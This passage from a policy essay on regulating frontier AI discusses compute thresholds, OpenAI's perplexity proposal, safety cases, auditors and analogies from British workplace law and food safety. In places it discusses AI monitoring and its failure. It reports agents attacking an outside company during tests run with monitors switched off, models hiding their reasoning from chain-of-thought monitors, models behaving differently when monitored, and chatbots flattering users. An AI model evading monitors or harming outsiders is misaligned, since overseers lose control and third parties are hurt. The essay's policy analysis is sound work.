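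However, he has much the same doubt about compulsory testing, even though tests produce scores. A score helps a regulator only if the law attaches a consequence to it, and the company can still dispute the score. Results depend so heavily on test conditions that the regulator could get a high score and the company a low one, both from honest tests. A law can prevent this dispute by fixing every detail of the test, but then developers know exactly what to prepare for, so Goodhart's law applies.

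Courts need less from a measurement than defenders of measurable duties suggest. An American court reviewing an agency's decision mainly asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. A numerical threshold shortens this review, but the agency must still explain why it requires 80 correct answers rather than 70. Clear statutory wording has become more important, though, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. An agency that wants discretion over what counts as an adequate safeguard therefore needs Congress to grant it.

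### Checking rivals and other governments

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Such a company may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too. It cannot inspect their offices, so it needs evidence that rivals can share without revealing their methods.

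Governments have the same problem and trust one another even less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the amount of computation used to train a model. Members would check one another by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners used them. Such checks are feasible, if at all, because chips are physical objects. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that frontier developers need many chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. Foreign inspectors could not verify a promise to be careful in the same way.

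Measurement comes closest to being necessary here, because there is no shared court or regulator to settle disagreements about whether somebody tried hard enough. But even this proposal relies partly on judgment, because it would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and its members would have to decide which research that is.

### Counting computation

A developer can calculate the computation a training run will need before the model exists. For most language models, a good approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about

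6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

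Training computation appeals to regulators because the figure is available early and an auditor can compare it with records of chips and electricity. A high computation threshold also exempts small companies that could never afford a training run that large. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models.

Training computation can become a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that better algorithms could significantly reduce the computation an advanced model needs. If they halved the requirement every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses computation that a training threshold doesn't count. The threshold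 also doesn't measure what a model is for. A large weather model could exceed a threshold that a small model designed for biology never approaches, although the EU's rule wouldn't capture the weather model because it covers only general-purpose models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that regulators should use training compute to identify models that warrant notification and closer study, but should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. It also concludes that they should update the threshold as the technology changes. The EU largely follows this approach. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and it is up to the developer of a model above it to argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

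### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity could reflect some of the progress that a count of computation misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman based their proposed limits on it, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gives each token of a text before seeing that token. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that is about 0.354, a kind of average probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or 2.83. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of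 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. The table converts some published figures back to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms. Microsoft's figure comes from its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
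|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The score differences between rows look tiny for such different models. Pachocki grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear below 0.70. He treats this uncertainty as a reason for developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

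Much of the early response was favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, doubted that it was exactly right but preferred it to computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

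A more damaging objection comes from OpenAI's own graph, where, as thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from models that reason step by step, which perplexity does not measure. A limit set somewhat below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed all of that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement may have distorted the graph's shape, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

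Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 20. A model that divides the passage into 25 tokens scores 20/25 = 0.8 per token, while one that divides it into 20 longer tokens scores 20/20 = 1.0 and looks less capable. A company could therefore choose longer tokens to stay within a limit. Suleyman suggests dividing by the text's length in bytes instead, which would give both models the same score.

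Scores also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal codebase, so a model with little training on computer code would score badly even if it were very capable in biology. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same text. Figures that other companies cannot verify are a poor basis for a limit meant to let rivals check one another.

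Diario TI, citing The Next Web, notes that the November essay also does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that passed it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### A countable trigger for a broad duty

A model's perplexity would determine when a company had to stop and show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with monitorability (people's ability to follow what a model is doing). Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Even this prominent proposal for governing by a number therefore uses the number only to determine when the rule applies to a company, and people must still judge whether the company has met its duty.

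Regulators have good reason not to turn monitorability into a simple score. Companies monitor a model's chain of thought on the assumption that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there if they don't train its reasoning to look acceptable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki thinks this assumption is weakening, partly because models can do more thinking without writing it down. If the law rewarded a high score, a company might train its models to produce reassuring reasoning, and the score would rise as the monitoring became less reliable.

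The AI Act already combines a countable trigger with a broad duty. Once a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, its developer must ordinarily assess and mitigate systemic risks, including some for which no good test exists. A mistake in the trigger does limited damage, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to write an unnecessary assessment, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below it. If the law instead treated every model below 10²⁵ operations as safe, the developer of a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have met its whole duty, and the regulator could do nothing.

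Amodei's proposed speed limit, by contrast, attaches an easily measured duty to a trigger that is hard to measure. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The trigger depends on whether a model is "much more capable", and Amodei would leave capability thresholds to a qualified agency without proposing values himself. A company that disagreed with the agency could contest the start of the waiting period but would have little room to dispute its length. The trigger benefits more from a number than the duty does, because companies need to know whether the law covers them before they can comply.

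A trigger can still have a streetlight effect. A trigger based on computation covers the developers of large models, who may have little to do with a welfare office that uses a small program and offers no appeal. For harms that depend on how many people use a system, the number of users would be a better trigger. The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can consider a model's reach when designating it, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

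The defenders' argument about proof still holds. A regulator can use a count of operations to prove that a company had to assess its model's effect on the concentration of power. But if the company submits ten careless pages, the regulator must also persuade a court that they are careless, and the count is not evidence of that.

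## How have regulators enforced duties that no score captures?

Regulators in other fields have long had to judge whether a company's safety plan is careless. British inspectors prosecute employers that fail to do what is "reasonably practicable". Oil companies in the North Sea must persuade a regulator that a platform is safe before operating it, and some American states make factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. None of these duties sets a score for companies to reach. Governments have managed to enforce them, although companies have often responded by producing paperwork.

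### Rules about equipment, results and planning

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or a procedure, such as a particular filter. A performance-based rule requires a measured result, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit, and lets the firm choose the method. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and usually show that it follows the plan.

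If a government can measure the result cheaply, a performance-based rule usually works best, because firms can look for the least expensive way to comply. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe equipment. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds, and meat is one of their examples. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. A 1996 management-based rule requires meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose points at which to control them, set a limit for each point and record whether they keep to it.

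Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Coglianese and Lazer's condition for prescribing equipment requires firms to be similar and technology to be stable. The few frontier developers work in similar ways, but a safeguard that a law prescribed this year could be obsolete by next year.

A management-based rule can backfire if it covers only half of the job. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a review of its processes will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The review is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now suppose the firm also sees a 10 per cent chance that the review will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the government will then force it to spend $2 million on the remedy. The average value of the review becomes

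0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm would rather not look. An AI company that had to fix every danger it discovered would have the same reason to leave untested risks alone. The law would have to require the investigation as well as the remedy, and Coglianese and Lazer expect that most management-based rules will need to enforce both.

### What is "reasonably practicable"?

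Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work may endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

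Suppose a machine guard would reduce the chance of a worker's death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 over the machine's life. It would prevent 0.009 deaths on average, which is worth £18,000 if a life is valued at £2 million. An employer could hardly refuse a £25,000 guard, but could refuse one that cost £1 million. Inspectors seldom need this calculation because they usually compare the employer's precautions with good industry practice, much of which appears in published guidance.

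The Act makes a breach easier to prove than its wording suggests. A prosecutor has to show that the employer exposed people to a risk, but not that anyone was harmed. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over bacteria in its cooling towers, although the prosecution had not proved that any member of the public had inhaled them. Under section 40, the employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

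Section 40 weakens the defenders' argument about proof, because it puts the burden on the side that knows more. An American legislature would struggle to do this for criminal trials, where the Constitution protects the accused. But California's penalties for AI developers are civil, and legislatures have more freedom to shift the burden in civil cases.

Courts convict most employers whom inspectors prosecute. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, completed 246 criminal prosecutions in 2024–25 and won convictions in 96 per cent. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's note, reports 250 prosecutions, an 88 per cent conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines for the following year. These rates show that courts can apply a duty with no number in it. They are weaker evidence of how many breaches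 inspectors find, because HSE chooses which cases to bring and many of them follow an injury.

Notices do more to prevent accidents. In 2024–25, HSE issued about 3,200 notices ordering employers to make improvements and 1,200 prohibiting work that put people at risk of death or serious injury. An inspector can issue a notice on the spot, and the employer may then appeal to a tribunal.

One such appeal shows that a company can use a measurement to overturn a safety decision that inspectors were able to make without one. In 2013, inspectors saw corrosion on the stairways to the helicopter deck of a Chevron installation in the North Sea and issued a notice prohibiting their use. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it passed the British standard for strength. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal could take the later test into account and cancel the notice.

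It is harder to say how many lives the Act has saved. Deaths at work have fallen greatly since 1974, and British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* reports a record low for 2025–26, based on provisional figures. But Britain has also lost most of its mines and much of its heavy industry. The same statistics include 2,146 deaths in 2024 from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after people breathe it in. Many of these people were exposed before the Act existed, and no count of accidents at the time would have revealed the harm.

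HSE can also be subject to the streetlight effect. It carried out almost 15,000 planned inspections related to ill health in its latest year, including a campaign on asthma from flour dust in bakeries. Gordons reports that HSE plans to focus next on stress and mental health, while recognising that their causes are harder to identify and quantify. The general duty already covers both, so HSE can turn to stress without waiting for a new law or a test.

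### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform restarted a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed one of its safety valves for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections of the platform had been "superficial to the point of being of little use".

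Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case and that HSE take over regulation from the Department of Energy. Under regulations that Parliament approved in 1992, an operator must identify what could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show that its precautions are adequate. It may not operate the installation until HSE has accepted the case. The case often includes calculations, such as how long a refuge will withstand a fire, but HSE does not base its decision on a single number.

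The British sector has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since then, but the number of leaks is a better measure of safety, as it is at refineries. Cullen also recommended a national database of leaks. Reported leaks have fallen considerably since the 1990s, but North Sea production has fallen too, and nobody can compare the same platforms with and without safety cases.

HSE has also found poor maintenance on installations whose safety cases it had accepted. Between 2004 and 2007, its inspectors visited nearly 100 of them to examine the equipment that prevents major accidents, and found that its upkeep varied widely. They could discover this only by inspecting the plant offshore.

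The most damaging criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation, which had also adopted them. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. More than 40 per cent of the hazards it listed had been left "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed, and Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety".

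### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and to write a plan for using less. A state-licensed planner must certify the plan, but the factory does not have to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer report that the regulations ask only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find options. In one survey, about 80 per cent of factories had still carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

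Massachusetts partly credited the law for an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But other New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average, so the fall alone doesn't show how much the planning achieved.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared factories subject to planning laws, which 14 states had adopted, with factories elsewhere. She estimated that the laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent for about six years after adoption. A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes affected releases.

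The effect may have faded because factories made the inexpensive changes first and then had few left to make. Managers may also have started copying the previous plan, or factories in other states may have caught up. These explanations have different implications for AI. If the easy improvements ran out, a planning law would still have been worth passing, but if managers were copying old plans, the regulator would need to demand something new every few years. Either way, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, consider the results of such approaches too small or unreliable for them to be the main form of environmental protection.

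Bennear could estimate the effect because a separate federal law required factories to report how many pounds of each chemical they released. The planning laws set no target for these releases, but without the reports nobody would know whether the planning laws had worked.

### Compliance for show

The record of bad planning is plainer in food safety. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Most fish processors, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, still had plans that broke the rules three years after the rules took effect.

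Coglianese and Lazer explain why such failures are hard to prevent. Governments use management-based rules because a firm knows its own hazards better than an inspector does. The firm can therefore most easily leave out the hazards that only it can find.

American law often treats a company more leniently if it has a code of conduct, staff training and a compliance office. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec finds little evidence that these measures reduce misconduct. A court can see a compliance office more easily than its effects, so a company can protect itself from liability without changing how it behaves.

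The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar process in civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not specify how employers should avoid it. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which gradually came to count as compliance. Edelman and colleagues' *When Organizations Rule* (2011) examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more likely over time to treat such structures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether the structures worked.

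A judge who cannot easily observe discrimination looks instead at the office that is supposed to prevent it, which is the streetlight effect without test scores. Replacing a capability threshold with a duty to have a safety process could produce the same mistake if regulators count policies and committees because those are easy to see.

Some of these structures do work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black employees in management. Employers that made a committee or a dedicated member of staff responsible for the result did better. Researchers could tell which structures worked and which were only for show because employers had to report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year.

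### What helped inspectors see through it?

The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant it covered, but they had learned to examine carcasses, and most could not judge an analysis of microbial hazards. They could check whether a plant followed its safety plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan would take up to five more years.

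FDA inspectors had too little access to fish processors. They visited each one about once a year and examined one type of product. About half the time, the plant was not making that product during the visit, so inspectors could only read the records. A firm has little reason to record its own failures honestly unless an employee might report it. Coglianese and Lazer cite one critic who wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

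There is better evidence that inspections backed by penalties reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Many of the rules those inspectors enforced were quite specific, so the result may not apply to a broad duty. Inspection is also rare under some broad duties, including the management-based rule on chemical hazards that covered the refinery at Texas City.

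Good data on harm can also show when a plan has been written but not carried out. The Department of Agriculture sampled meat for Salmonella before and after its planning rule. Contamination fell by between 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the type of meat, even though the plans were poor. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The results still show that counting violations of a planning rule can understate what the rule achieved.

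Measurement helped in nearly all of these cases, as defenders of measurable duties can fairly point out. Data on pounds of chemicals, leaks and Salmonella samples showed whether a regime was working across a whole industry. But these measurements did not define what each company had to do, so regulators could enforce the duty before the data existed and improve it later.

### Suing after the harm

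A legislature can also leave safety to the courts and make companies pay for the harm they cause. This requires no advance testing, because courts look at what happened. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a wrongful-death claim by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before he killed himself. No capability threshold covered this harm, which Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* gives as an example of what AI law should address.

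*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that liability gives a company too little reason to take care if the harm could exceed everything it owns, or if it is unlikely to be sued. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

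Companies can also escape liability when the harm is diffuse. If a model costs a million people $50 each, none of them will hire a lawyer to recover it. A class action can combine their claims, but they must still show that the model caused their losses. People who gradually lost influence over their government to many AI systems would not know whom to sue, and a court could not restore that influence by awarding them money.

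A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would make more money available after a disaster. But insurers would have to estimate the probability of a disaster to set a price, which raises the same measurement problem. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. The bill could help people in Garcia's position, but liability is weakest for the catastrophic and gradual harms that most worry critics of the present rules.

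### What could an AI inspector check?

An inspector could check a good deal about a frontier developer without a test score.

| Measure | What an inspector could check from records or on site | Where a score would matter |
|---|---|---|
| California's laws on AI evaluators (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Whether evaluators are registered, qualified and independent | Only in the evaluators' own work |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a developer's records match its safety commitments | Where a commitment depends on a threshold |
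| The US Senate's draft duty of care | What a developer knew about a danger, and which precautions it took or rejected | As evidence that a danger was foreseeable |
| The EU AI Act | Whether a developer assessed the required risks and reported serious incidents | In judging whether it placed a model in the right tier of risk |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Whether the safeguards in the argument are switched on and have staff to run them | For claims about what a model can do or tends to do |

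The hardest part of each is judging quality. An inspector can easily see that an audit took place, but needs expertise to tell whether the auditor looked in the right places.

### Who pays the auditor?

California has made the most progress on this. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and another that creates a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, he also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies and whether to define an adequate audit. The two laws therefore regulate who may evaluate AI before the state has decided what counts as an adequate audit.

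Evaluators usually work under contract to the company they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new laws, has heard from some who soften their findings: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for a favourable rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic also supports.

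An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a fund could help. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

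The Gujarat scheme relied partly on a measurement that a second person could repeat. An AI regulator could ask a second evaluator to repeat a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but would find it harder to check an opinion that a company had thought seriously about manipulation. It could still give two auditors the same records and compare their findings. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, which would make such comparisons possible.

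Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when audits are compulsory, organisations tend to do the minimum the law requires, and assessors may find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The meat plants' incomplete hazard analyses support his point. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show, but evidence from other fields suggests that this depends on whether inspectors can recognise a poor audit.

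### A duty of care for AI developers

US senators have discussed a duty closer to Britain's. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September 2026 that a draft would require developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". A later Reuters report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), said the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Like section 40 of the British Act, this would make the company explain itself, though the reports do not say who would bear the burden of proof in court, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

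British inspectors can answer that question by pointing to good practice built up over decades. AI has much less of it, but some exists. After the Hugging Face attack, few people would call it reasonable to run hundreds of agents on hacking tasks with the available monitors switched off. An inspector could use company records to show that the monitors were off.

AI Central argues that a duty of care and outside audits would not have dealt with the causes of that attack, because they do not address how companies isolate their tests or repair flaws in their own systems. This is too pessimistic about broad duties. The British Act doesn't mention cooling towers, but it still covered the Science Museum's. Whether an American duty would cover a company's test environment depends on its wording. The Senate draft concerns product design, but the agents did their damage during an internal test.

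The draft would also leave out many of the risks that critics want regulated. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A duty to take reasonable steps could just as easily cover manipulation or harm to mental health. Legislators seem to have limited the draft to risks they consider severe or can agree on, so the difficulty of enforcing unmeasured duties can't be the only reason they left out the others.

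Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of mid-October, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's rival draft is narrower still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only with a federal judge's agreement, and only for a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Registered evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours.

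Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and may revive or replace these proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor could check much of that by asking who approved each change and whether anyone read it first.

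### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine developers, including for withholding information or refusing access to a model, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

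These powers let the Commission see more than a company publishes, which the FDA's fish inspectors could not do. If a company's public documents contain no tiers of risk for manipulation, as OpenAI's do not, officials can ask for the fuller version and check whether it has any. They can discover that an assessment is missing without running a test, but to reject one that exists, they would need staff who understand the subject well enough to explain to a court what it overlooked.

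The Commission will find it harder to act on risks that the code of practice leaves companies to identify. If a developer decides that its model poses no systemic risk through the concentration of power, an official who disagrees has to show that a competent assessment would have found one. The 42 meat plants with incomplete analyses are an encouraging precedent, because reviewers proved, without measuring any harm, that the analyses had left out hazards. But microbiologists broadly agree on which bacteria can grow in meat, while researchers have no comparable agreement about how AI concentrates power.

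### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases in its own reviews, which gives an inspector an argument to examine. In a safety case, the company might argue that agents in a test can't attack an outside company unnoticed, because the test is isolated, monitors read the agents' reasoning and staff respond to alerts. An inspector could visit unannounced, check whether the monitors are running and ask who received the last alert and what they did. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, an inspector would have found the monitors switched off.

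Other parts of the argument need tests. If a safety case relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning, someone has to measure how often the model can evade them. A poor score could defeat the argument, but a passing score would support only the claim tested and wouldn't settle whether the whole system is safe.

The Nimrod review warns that the people who write such cases can skew them towards what they expect to find. OpenAI's staff have commercial reasons to believe that a model is ready, and a record of releases without disaster could reassure them as thirty years of flying reassured the Nimrod's engineers. OpenAI also says that its approach to risk draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can be certified under it for having a suitable management system, but this doesn't establish that any particular model is safe.

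OpenAI decides for itself whether its safety cases are good enough, and current American law doesn't require a regulator's approval before it releases a model. A North Sea operator has to convince HSE that its safety case is good enough before it can start production, and inspectors can later visit the platform to check whether the case is still accurate.

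## Can neglected risks be measured, and what would that cost?

Regulators in other fields have used counts of chemical releases, leaks and Salmonella to help judge whether broad duties were working, and some researchers want similar measures for AI. They accept that tests run before a model is released miss much, but they would respond by measuring more, especially what happens once people are using the model. How realistic this middle position is depends on whether anyone can build the missing measures and who would pay for them.

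### Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about an AI system's behaviour and effects after its release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the subject in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on 87 papers and on three workshops attended by more than 250 people from government, companies and universities. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

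| Category | What it asks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | There is often no reliable set of correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Records are scattered over many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Little is known about how using it changes people's behaviour |
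| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | The rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any one case |

Rao and colleagues describe tests before release as "now common", but they call good practice, proven methods and even shared terms for monitoring after release "nascent". *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites their NIST report as evidence that far more resources go to testing before release than to monitoring afterwards. That is plausible, but the report draws on opinions and published work and does not compare budgets.

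Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues listed more kinds of difficulty in this category than in any other. They suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Participants wanted to know, for example, how to monitor a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users.

Some participants named the streetlight effect as a major obstacle to good monitoring. The NIST report is open to the same criticism. To keep its task manageable, it covers only AI systems and the components they interact with directly, not indicators for society as a whole or broader economic trends. Its category of large-scale impacts therefore leaves out much of what worries critics of AI regulation, including the concentration of power.

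### From a worry about dependence to a number

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a useful test of the middle position, because it is not among the risks OpenAI tracks, but researchers have already tried to measure it. They first have to define it, since a person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be lonely, fond of it or unable to stop, and only the last is clearly dependence.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a trial of chatbot use that measured these conditions separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questionnaires for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. MIT's companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), prints the questions. For emotional dependence, participants rated their agreement with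 five statements from 1 to 5, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." The statements about problematic use covered lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and hiding the habit from family.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) draws the boundary elsewhere, with a scale that also covers whether people regard the AI as an emotional companion. Someone could regard it that way without being harmed, so the two scales could produce quite different results for the same users. A regulator concerned with harm would do better to count people who both are distressed at losing access and report lost sleep or failed attempts to stop. It should fix that definition before seeing any results, or a company could pick whichever scale made its product look best.

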